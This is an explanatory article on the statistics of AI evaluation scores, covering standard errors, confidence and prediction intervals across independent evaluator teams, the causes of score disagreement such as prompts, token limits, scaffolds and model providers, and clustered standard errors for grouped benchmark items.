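# Confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores across independent evaluator teams

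## Scores, standard errors and independent evaluator teams

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A team assembles a set of questions or tasks, called items, runs the system on them, marks the results and reports a number, called the score. The system may be a language model alone, or a model with tools and software around it, such as a program that lets it run code and read the output. The same model can score quite differently with other tools or software, so the score applies to the whole system.

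Most scores are averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives each item a mark, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean of the marks as the score. A system that gets 360 of 500 items right scores 72 percent. (Some evaluations allow partial credit; the averaging works the same way.)

An evaluator team is any group that runs an evaluation with its own code, prompts, settings and judgement. Developers test their own systems and publish the scores. Governments have set up institutes to run evaluations, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) now has ten members, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British member is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose *International evaluation best practice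 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes comparability between evaluations as one aim of the network's first written guidance. In the United States, this work takes place within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026, NIST also announced a programme to test models on data that their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

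Independent evaluators outside government include university groups and organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents (systems that carry out longer tasks with tools). NAAIMES (2026) refers evaluators of agents to METR's example protocol, among other documents. *NIST benchmark reliability*, by a Princeton group, draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 runs of benchmarks (fixed sets of items that many teams reuse).

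The usual reason for wanting more than one team is that a developer has an interest in how its own product scores, which makes its results harder to trust. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies "grade their own homework" and that the large developers also mostly decide who else may test, who pays and what the public can read. This has begun to change. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their labs, and an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have yearly third-party audits from 2028.

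But an outside audit doesn't have to repeat anyone's test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' published safety plans, and gave OpenAI's plan 25 percent for third-party replication. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators when it decides deeper testing is necessary, but makes no general commitment to have them replicate its evaluations.

There is also a measurement reason to use several teams, which would hold even if everyone trusted the developer. Nobody can tell from one team's score how much it depends on that team's prompts, settings and marking. Chemists measuring a pollutant have the same problem, so they send portions of one sample to several laboratories and compare the results.

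### Five teams, one system

Suppose five teams independently run the same evaluation on system A and report scores of 68, 71, 72, 74 and 75. The mean score is 360/5 = 72.

The standard deviation describes how far individual values typically lie from their mean. Take each team's distance from 72 (−4, −1, 0, 2 and 3), square the distances, add them to get 30, divide by 4, and take the square root:

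standard deviation = √(30/4) = √7.5 = 2.74 points

The divisor is 4 rather than 5 because the mean was calculated from the same five scores, so the distances from it tend to be slightly too small. The resulting standard deviation describes how much scores vary between teams, and a team two or three points from the average is unremarkable here.

The standard error describes the average instead. Imagine that five other teams, drawn from the same pool of competent evaluators, had done the work. Their mean would probably have come out a little above or below 72, and so would the mean of another five, and another. The standard error is the standard deviation of all those imaginary means. Nobody has to recruit the extra teams to estimate it, because the spread within one panel is enough:

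standard error = standard deviation / √(number of teams) = 2.74/√5 = 1.22 points

Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, checks this shortcut with a medical example. Blood sugar in 36 people has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives a standard error of 30/√36 = 5. He then simulates the study 10,000 times, and the 10,000 means have a standard deviation of 5.01.

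Adding teams lowers the standard error because their average becomes steadier, but it does not make the teams agree more closely. If twenty teams had tested system A and disagreed to the same degree, the standard deviation would still be about 2.74, while the standard error would fall to 2.74/√20 = 0.61.

It is easy to confuse the standard error with the standard deviation. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists this among the most frequent data-entry errors when researchers pool studies. Habibzadeh suspects that some authors prefer to report the standard error because it is always smaller and makes the data look less variable. A reader who mistook the standard error of 1.22 for the standard deviation of the five teams' scores would think the teams more than twice as consistent as they are.

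### What "95 percent" refers to

A 95 percent confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The textbook recipe, which Miller gives for evaluation scores, is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. For system A:

72 ± 1.96 × 1.22 = 72 ± 2.4, or 69.6 to 74.4

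Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, designed them so that if researchers compute 95 percent intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95 percent of those intervals will contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this percentage describes the long run of intervals and not any single one, so the range from 69.6 to 74.4 either contains the true value or does not.

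Most people read it otherwise. They take a 95 percent interval to mean that the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between these particular limits. To make that kind of statement an analyst needs something extra, a prior distribution, which is an explicit assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. (Statisticians call the result a credible interval.)

Experienced researchers make this mistake too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2 percent recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. One of the statements was "we can be 95% confident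 that the true mean lies between" the limits, and Habibzadeh's own tutorial uses nearly the same words. Other researchers later criticised the questionnaire on methodological grounds, so the 2 percent figure may be too low, but the other studies in the review also found widespread error.

Many people also misread a 95 percent confidence interval as the range that will contain 95 percent of future results, a mistake that matters more when several teams are involved. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even in the most favourable case, a repeat study of exactly the same precision, the chance is 83 percent. The repeat has its own error, so the gap between the two means is typically √2 times as large as the error of either. For system A, the repeat study would be a fresh panel of five teams. A single further team's score is less predictable than a panel average, and its chance of landing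 between 69.6 and 74.4 is only about 58 percent, assuming normally distributed scores and taking the standard deviation of 2.74 as exact. Two of the five original scores, 68 and 75, already lie outside the interval.

95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time in the long run only if every assumption behind the calculation is true, as Greenland and colleagues note. Several of those assumptions can fail with a panel of evaluator teams.

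The first problem is that five teams are too few for a multiplier of 1.96. Miller justifies 1.96 by the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a normal distribution. That reasoning suits a benchmark with thousands of items, but an interval from five teams needs a larger multiplier, so ±2.4 is too narrow.

The formula also assumes that the five scores are independent. Two teams that share code and settings provide less evidence than two independent teams. Not every participant in a joint test counts as a team, either. UK AISI lists nine participants in the network's third joint testing exercise, on AI agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented roles and finds that the institutes that led each of the network's three exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and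 phishing for the third exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model, so its work, though valuable, adds no extra score. Putting the number of participants under the square root would therefore make the standard error too small.

Adan and colleagues argue that independence requires more than running the model. Evaluators must also be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. A team that needs the developer's approval to publish may run a sound test whose result never appears. If eight teams tested system A and only the five highest scores were published, the arithmetic above would still produce an interval, but it would be too high.

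Errors that all the teams share do not show up in the spread of their scores either. If every team uses an answer key that is wrong on 3 percent of the items, all five scores shift by about the same amount, so the spread and the standard error stay about the same.

### Three questions with different answers

"The true value", as used so far, could mean at least three things. The table gives a rough interval for each. All three intervals use the 1.96 multiplier, so they are somewhat too narrow for a panel of five.

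| Question about system A | What could have come out differently | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| What would the average team get on these items? | Which teams did the testing | 72 ± 2.4 |
| What would the average team get on new items of the same kind? | Which teams did the testing, and which items they used | 72 ± 4.6, if item-sampling error is 2 points |
| What will the next team report on these items? | Which teams did the testing, and how the next team works | 72 ± 5.9 |

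The textbook interval of ±2.4 treats the items as fixed. This is reasonable if people care about the items themselves, such as a list of specific dangerous tasks that a system must not be able to complete.

More often, people care about the underlying skill that the items test. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes the questions as a draw from a "question universe" and argues that the average over that universe is the real object of interest. All five teams used the same items, so a draw that happened to suit system A would raise all five scores together without changing their spread. The uncertainty from the draw, called the item-sampling error, therefore has to be estimated from something other than the disagreement between teams. If this error were 2 points, the combined standard error would be √(1.22²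 + 2²) = 2.35 and the interval ±4.6. Recruiting more teams would help only up to a point, since even with a thousand teams using the same items, the interval would still be about ±3.9.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for a single evaluator in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They use "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed items and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar items, and they analyse results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In these cases, one model did better on the benchmark's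 questions, but the data don't establish whether it would also do better on other similar questions.

A sixth team's score may differ from the five-team average of 72 because that average has a standard error of 1.22 and because teams work differently (standard deviation 2.74). The combined standard error is √(2.74² + 1.22²) = 3.0, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 72 ± 5.9 (1.96 × 3.0). A sixth team could therefore report 67 or 77 without anyone having made a mistake. Adding more teams would barely narrow the interval, which cannot fall much below ±5.4 while teams continue to disagree this much. A regulator who commissions one outside test faces this uncertainty, as does a developer waiting to learn whether an outside score will match its own.

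Statisticians call such a range a prediction interval. The range of 72 ± 5.9 is for the score the next team will report, including noise. Medical researchers use a similar interval when they pool trials, but theirs should contain the true effect in a new study, before that study's own sampling error is added (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). Simulations in that paper also give a reason for caution with small panels. When only a few studies are pooled, most prediction intervals are wide enough to cover nearly all true effects, but some cover far too few, and coverage is 95 percent only on average.

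## Why teams get different scores for the same system

The arithmetic for system A doesn't explain why one team reported 68 and another 75. Real teams' scores differ partly because an evaluation involves dozens of small decisions, and partly because people make mistakes. The standard deviation combines both sources of variation, but they need different treatment. Teams should fix their mistakes, but two sensible ways of running the same test will keep giving different scores however carefully everyone checks the code.

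### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This was the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now called NAAIMES, which published the results just before its opening meeting in San Francisco. The model is long out of date, and the network acknowledged even then that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models. But the institutes mainly wanted to learn about joint testing, and they published their scores side by side and looked for the reasons behind the differences.

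| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, percent correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 | Four worked examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The network doesn't define the "±", but a little arithmetic identifies it. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and its test set has 1,319 items, each either right or wrong. For a score p on n items of this kind, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n):

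UK: √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) = 0.0061, or 0.6 points

US: √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319) = 0.0051, or 0.5 points

Both results match the published figures, so the "±" is one standard error. The 95 percent intervals would be about twice as wide, at ±1.2 and ±1.0.

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had even used the same eight examples. To find the cause, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The differences came from token limits and answer parsing. A token limit caps how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may write. Step-by-step reasoning takes space, so a low limit can stop the model before it reaches its answer. In parsing,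 a program picks the final answer out of the model's text, and it can miss an answer written in a form it doesn't look for.

Singapore's corrected score was 6.3 points higher, with about 83 more of the 1,319 answers counted as right. The three scores were then within 1.6 points of each other. The British team apparently used different worked examples from the ones the other two teams shared, and this and chance may both have contributed to the remaining gap.

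The institutes reported no errors on SQuAD 2.0. The benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model will make something up. Its F1 score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer. The institutes agreed on a broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the wording mattered. The American team spent extra time optimising its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's and 5.2 points higher than the Singaporean team's. Because the teams varied their prompts on purpose, this spread may be larger than three teams would normally produce. Still, a competent evaluator could have used any of the three set-ups, and a reader who saw only one score would have had no reason to expect the others to be so different.

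(The pilot also included MMMLU, a benchmark in fourteen languages. Only the American institute ran it, so it provides no evidence about differences between teams.)

### From benchmark to score

Teams can get different scores on the same benchmark because its name does not fully determine the test. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small open model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores were 21.7 points apart on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, and 22.7 points apart on BBQ, which tests for social bias, because the packages were measuring different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, one package compared the probabilities the model gave to the complete answers, while another compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. These gaps are a good reason to ask which code a team ran, but they don't show how far two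 teams would differ if they ran the same code.

Teams also choose the prompt and the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, looked at four public code libraries that include GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. Each library words the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.0. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent.

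Those six points could be due to chance rather than the prompt. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 77 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied by about as much when Epoch repeated the test with the same implementation. Epoch thinks prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple question sets, though they mattered more for older models and still matter for agents.

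Temperature can have a clearer effect on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests in which two unnamed open models, E and F, worked through hacking puzzles. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39 percent. Model F was less sensitive, perhaps because its other sampling settings already excluded unlikely words. A team that reports its temperature and leaves out those other settings has therefore not given enough information for anyone to repeat the test. (The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name model F as the sensitive one, but the detailed analysis points to model E, so somebody probably swapped the labels.)

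Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, NAAIMES's best-practice document of July 2026, attributes this partly to how providers batch requests.

Token limits also affect agents' scores, up to a point. Seah and colleagues calculated from completed runs what the success rate would have been under lower limits. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, the rate barely reached 5 percent at 150,000 tokens, compared with roughly 8 to 10 percent in runs with a limit of 2.5 million. Doubling that limit to 5 million made almost no difference. Two teams with high limits would therefore probably get similar scores, while a team that set a low limit to save money could report little more than half their score.

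Of the choices in setting up a benchmark, the scaffold has the largest effect that Epoch reports. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software, changing the scaffold shifted the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Teams have good reasons to choose different scaffolds. A team that wants to compare models will usually give them all the same simple scaffold, while a team that wants to know how much a model can do will look for the scaffold that suits that model best, which makes the scores somewhat less comparable.

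The environments agents work in, such as virtual machines with the right files on them, also break. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a system solves 70 percent of the tasks that run, a team that leaves out the other 23 reports 70 percent, while a team that counts them as failures reports 66.8 percent. In the hacking tests, the instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search suggested environment faults in 40 percent of model F's failed attempts on that benchmark and 13 percent of model E's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so better agents might have got past the faults, but the scores are probably too low.

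Scores can also depend on which company runs the model. Several companies may offer the same open model over the internet, and the quality of their service can vary. Epoch put GPQA Diamond questions to several open models through different providers, averaged four runs for each, and found that scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, or returned empty or cut-off answers. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case the instruction about how hard the model should reason didn't reach it properly, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. New models fared worse than established ones, and those are the models evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test.

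This experiment somewhat overstates the problem for a careful team. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, but for its own published scores it normally retries until the errors are gone. Some provider differences, however, produce no error message. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve a compressed version of a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Li and colleagues compared compressed and uncompressed versions of three small models and found a median difference of 1.7 points, with one case of 20.7. The type of connection can also affect scores. MiniMax, a model developer, reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one, although this is the company's own figure.

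A program can check multiple-choice answers and a test suite can check code, but a human or a second model has to grade open-ended answers, and some graders are stricter than others.

Elicitation effort affects nearly all of these stages, because a team with more time can try more prompts, adjust the token limit, find a better scaffold and check the transcripts for problems. More effort usually raises the score, so the average across several teams may be a poor answer to some questions. The three SQuAD scores average 77.8, but the American score of 82.7 is better evidence of how well Llama could do with good prompting. All three scores count equally when estimating what a typical evaluator will report.

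### Bugs and defensible choices

A practical test is to show the team its own transcripts and ask whether the team would change its result. The Singaporean institute changed its GSM8K score once it knew about the parsing and token limits, but no team had a reason to withdraw a SQuAD score. The table shows the same test applied to each stage of an evaluation.

| Stage | A bug | A defensible choice |
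|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Using an old copy whose answer key has known errors | Running all the items, or a stated subset |
| Prompt | Naming a file that doesn't exist | Giving worked examples, or none |
| Sampling settings | A setting that never reaches the model | A temperature of 0.5, or of 1.0 |
| Token limit | Cutting answers short without noticing | Fixing a budget and reporting it |
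| Answer parsing | Rejecting "(B)" because the program expects "B" | Enforcing a format that the prompt clearly asks for |
| Scaffold and environment | A tool that crashes, or a web search that finds the answer key | One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each |
| Model provider | Counting failed requests as wrong answers by accident | The developer's own service, or a third party's |
| Grading | A grader model that misreads its instructions | A strict marking guide, or a lenient one |
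| Elicitation effort | Tuning the prompt on the items that produce the final score | A day of tuning, or a month |

Whether a setting is a bug or a reasonable choice sometimes depends on what the test is meant to measure. A low token limit is a bug in a test of the best a model can do, but reasonable in a test of what it can do at low cost. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, but says that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

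The between-team standard deviation, tau, is meant to measure how much scores differ because of the teams' methods. It should therefore include the effects of defensible choices and exclude those of bugs, as far as the bugs can be found. Before one institute corrected a fault in its parser, the highest and lowest GSM8K scores were 6.5 points apart, and the fault caused most of that gap. A tau calculated from those scores would have reflected the fault more than the differences between competent teams.

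A forecast of the next team's score should also account for bugs that team may have. One of the three institutes in the pilot had to correct a score, and the network reported the problem only because the institutes compared their results. If a sixth team tests system A alone and publishes without such a comparison, the prediction interval should allow for an occasional large error, usually a score that is too low. Cut-off answers, missing files and failed requests all lower a score, but some bugs raise it, such as internet access that lets an agent look up the solution.

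Teams that debug jointly, comparing logs until their scores line up, are no longer fully independent, and their final scores are close partly because they compared. Something similar can happen when a team works alone. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly served model, but a team that looks for bugs only when it disagrees with the developer will remove the errors that push its score away from the developer's and keep the ones that push it closer. Several teams working like this would agree with each other, and with the developer, more than their evidence justifies. Deciding on the checks beforehand and applying them to every run would help, and the pilot's participants discussed registering their experiments in advance.

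### What the network did next

The network held a second joint exercise in February 2025 and then a third, on AI agents, whose report appeared in January 2026. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran models E and F on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier puzzles.

This time, though, the institutes agreed on the set-up in advance. Each ran a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools, and the exercise used an American government centre's implementation of Cybench. Each institute then varied some of the settings. Seah and colleagues report the results by model, benchmark and setting, but don't give separate scores for the three institutes. The exercise can therefore show how individual settings affect scores, but not how far three teams would have differed if each had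 designed its own test. In the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and France and South Korea ran variations.

Most settings mattered less than the participants expected. In a statistical analysis of all the variations, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates. Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and only for model E. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect.

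"No significant effect" is weaker evidence than it may sound. With one alternative prompt, model F's success rate on Intercode dropped from 56.5 to 50.8 percent, and with another, model E's dropped from 67.5 to 62.0 percent. Differences of this size would matter a great deal when comparing two systems. Seah and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals remain wide despite ten attempts per task, so the data are compatible with prompts having either no effect or a noticeable one.

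The best-practice document of July 2026 draws on much of this experience to advise outside evaluators, although it largely leaves agent evaluations to other guides. It recommends recording the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings, keeping full logs, and reporting a standard error or an interval with each result. Following this advice makes it much easier for others to find out why a team's score was different.

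NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators split the items before they start. As a starting point, it suggests a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. It describes tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The split protects against inflated scores, but it leaves fewer items to measure with. If the British team had kept back a quarter of GSM8K for its final score, it would have had 330 questions, and its standard error would have doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 points. (The percentages are a rule of thumb, and NAAIMES notes that a large benchmark doesn't need so big a tuning set.)

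Many benchmarks come without a ready-made split, and evaluators are advised to construct their own. Five teams could then test the same system on five different selections of items, and chance differences between those selections would add to the spread in their scores. To isolate differences in method, the teams should agree on one split first.

### How often published scores disagree

Joint exercises involve a few institutes and a few models. To study public reporting as a whole, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then checked who had reported what.

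Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For these, readers cannot calculate the spread between teams, so they need an estimate from elsewhere to know how much another team's score might differ.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which more than one organisation had measured the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9 percent), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5 percent of the metric's scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, three organisations published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, that ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

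The paper also gives a much lower disagreement rate of 7.2 percent, but this is a share of all model–benchmark combinations with more than one reporting party. That is about 65 of roughly 900 combinations. Most of the 900 apparently have no two comparable scores on the same metric, so they count in the total but cannot count as disagreements. The 51.9 percent figure is the relevant one for how often two organisations disagree when their scores are comparable.

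However, the audit does not show that half of all repeated evaluations involve a real difference in method, because its 5 percent threshold ignores sampling error. On GPQA Diamond, five points is about ten questions, and Epoch saw variation of that size without changing the implementation. On a benchmark with 12,000 questions, a gap of four points would be far too large to be due to chance but would still fall below the threshold. The audit also compares the highest score with the lowest, so a model that many organisations have tested is more likely to exceed the threshold.

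Some disagreements may come from matching models and benchmarks by name. The most extreme example in the paper is Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, where one organisation reported 20.9 percent and another reported 61.8 percent. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may not have tested the same one. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken matches between benchmarks could inflate the number of apparent disagreements.

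Attributing each of the 94 groups to bugs, defensible choices or chance would require the settings behind each score, but most are missing. The audit found that 95.6 percent of results had no recorded token limit and 93.9 percent had no recorded temperature. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators reported an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers reported none.

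## The uncertainty inside one team's score

A team's score is uncertain even if the team records every setting and makes no mistakes. Other items of the same kind might have given a different score, and the system might answer the same items differently if tested again. The within-team standard error measures this uncertainty, and a team can calculate it from its own results alone.

### From single marks to a standard error

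Suppose a system has probability p of passing an item drawn at random from the kind of items a benchmark samples. Its mark is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average mark is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average and a fail lies p below it. The average squared distance, or variance, of a single mark is therefore

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

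standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows the true p, so the team uses its observed score instead. For a system that gets 360 of 500 items right, the estimated standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/500) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

| Number of items | Score | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 (as in GSM8K) | 95 percent | 0.6 points | ±1.2 |
| 500 (as in SWE-bench Verified) | 80 percent | 1.8 points | ±3.5 |
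| 198 (as in GPQA Diamond) | 80 percent | 2.8 points | ±5.6 |
| 43 | 50 percent | 7.6 points | ±14.9 |

Because n is under a square root, a team needs four times as many items to halve its standard error. The score matters as well, since p(1 − p) is largest at 50 percent and shrinks towards either end. A benchmark of 5,000 items has a standard error of 0.7 points when the score is 65 percent, slightly more than GSM8K has at 95 percent with about a quarter of the items. (This doesn't make easy benchmarks better at telling systems apart, because good systems all bunch up near the top.)

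Items with partial credit need the general formula, which is the same calculation as for the five teams and system A, with items in place of teams. If s is the standard deviation of the marks, then

standard error = √(s²/n)

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the item marks divided by √n, where n is the number of items. For pass-or-fail items with pass rate p, this is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)/n). Partial credit usually makes the marks less spread out, so the pass-or-fail formula usually overstates the standard error. If a third of 500 items earn 0, a third earn half a mark and a third earn 1, the standard error is 1.8 points, but the pass-or-fail formula gives 2.2. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the pass-or-fail formula throughout, even for partial-credit scores, which made some of its intervals too wide. The report's intervals for reading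 comprehension were probably too narrow, for a different reason.

### Items that come in groups

Both formulas assume that the items are independent draws. In a reading test, several questions usually refer to the same passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Five questions on one passage therefore provide less information than five questions on five passages.

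Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data of this kind. The formula adds a term for the items that belong together:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If both items in a pair score above the mean, or both below, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives approximately the ordinary standard error.

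The clustered standard error is easier to calculate by hand from the number of right answers in each passage. Suppose a test has four passages with five questions each, and a system gets 5, 5, 3 and 1 of them right. Its score is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, an average of 3.5 right answers per passage. The differences from that average are 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and their squares add up to 11. Dividing the square root of 11 by the 20 questions gives a clustered standard error of 0.166, or 16.6 percentage points, compared with 10.2 from the ordinary formula.

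Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column, calculated from his ratios, shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
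| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 questions |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 questions |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 questions |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is just over three times the ordinary one, so a team that ignored the grouping of questions by passage would report ±0.9 points instead of ±2.6.

Survey statisticians have a formula for predicting this loss in advance, the design effect. If each group has m items, grouping multiplies the variance by about

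1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well such predictions work on real results. One of his tests used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small maths model on them. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95 percent interval had about the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

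Qiu estimated ρ = 0.74 from separate questions. With m = 10, this gives a design effect of 7.7. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by the square root of the design effect, 2.77, gives 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 he observed.

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 code repositories, but results on tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated, with a median ρ of 0.034 across public submissions. A weak correlation can still matter when the groups are large. With about 42 tasks per repository, the design effect is roughly 2.4, which would raise the standard error in the first table from 1.8 points to 2.8. The true standard error is probably higher, since the repositories differ in size. This correction is only for readers who want to know how a system would do on repositories other than these 12.

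The clustered formula becomes unreliable when there are few groups, usually giving too small a standard error, because it must estimate the variation between groups from only a few of them. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time with ten templates, 53 percent with two repositories and never with one. He got better results by taking ρ from earlier data and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. Coverage on the sets with few groups rose to between 93 and 98 percent. For SWE-bench, published results from ten earlier submissions were enough to estimate ρ, and three were nearly as good. The method failed for one kind of score, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76 percent.

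### Why repeated runs help only up to a point

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a system may pass an item on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Miller therefore splits each mark into the system's average mark on that item, xᵢ, and a random part that changes from run to run. If the team runs every item K times and averages the marks, the variance of its score is

(variance of xᵢ between items + average run-to-run variance/K)/n

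K, the number of times the team repeats the test, divides only the run-to-run part. Repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of how the system does on these items, but no information about items the team didn't use. Using more items (a larger n) reduces both parts.

In Miller's example, the system's chance of passing an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. The table uses these values for a benchmark of 198 independent items.

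| Runs per item | Standard error for items of this kind | Standard error for these 198 items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 0 |

The middle column cannot fall below the item-sampling error of 2.1 points. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. In this example, four runs halve the single-run variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

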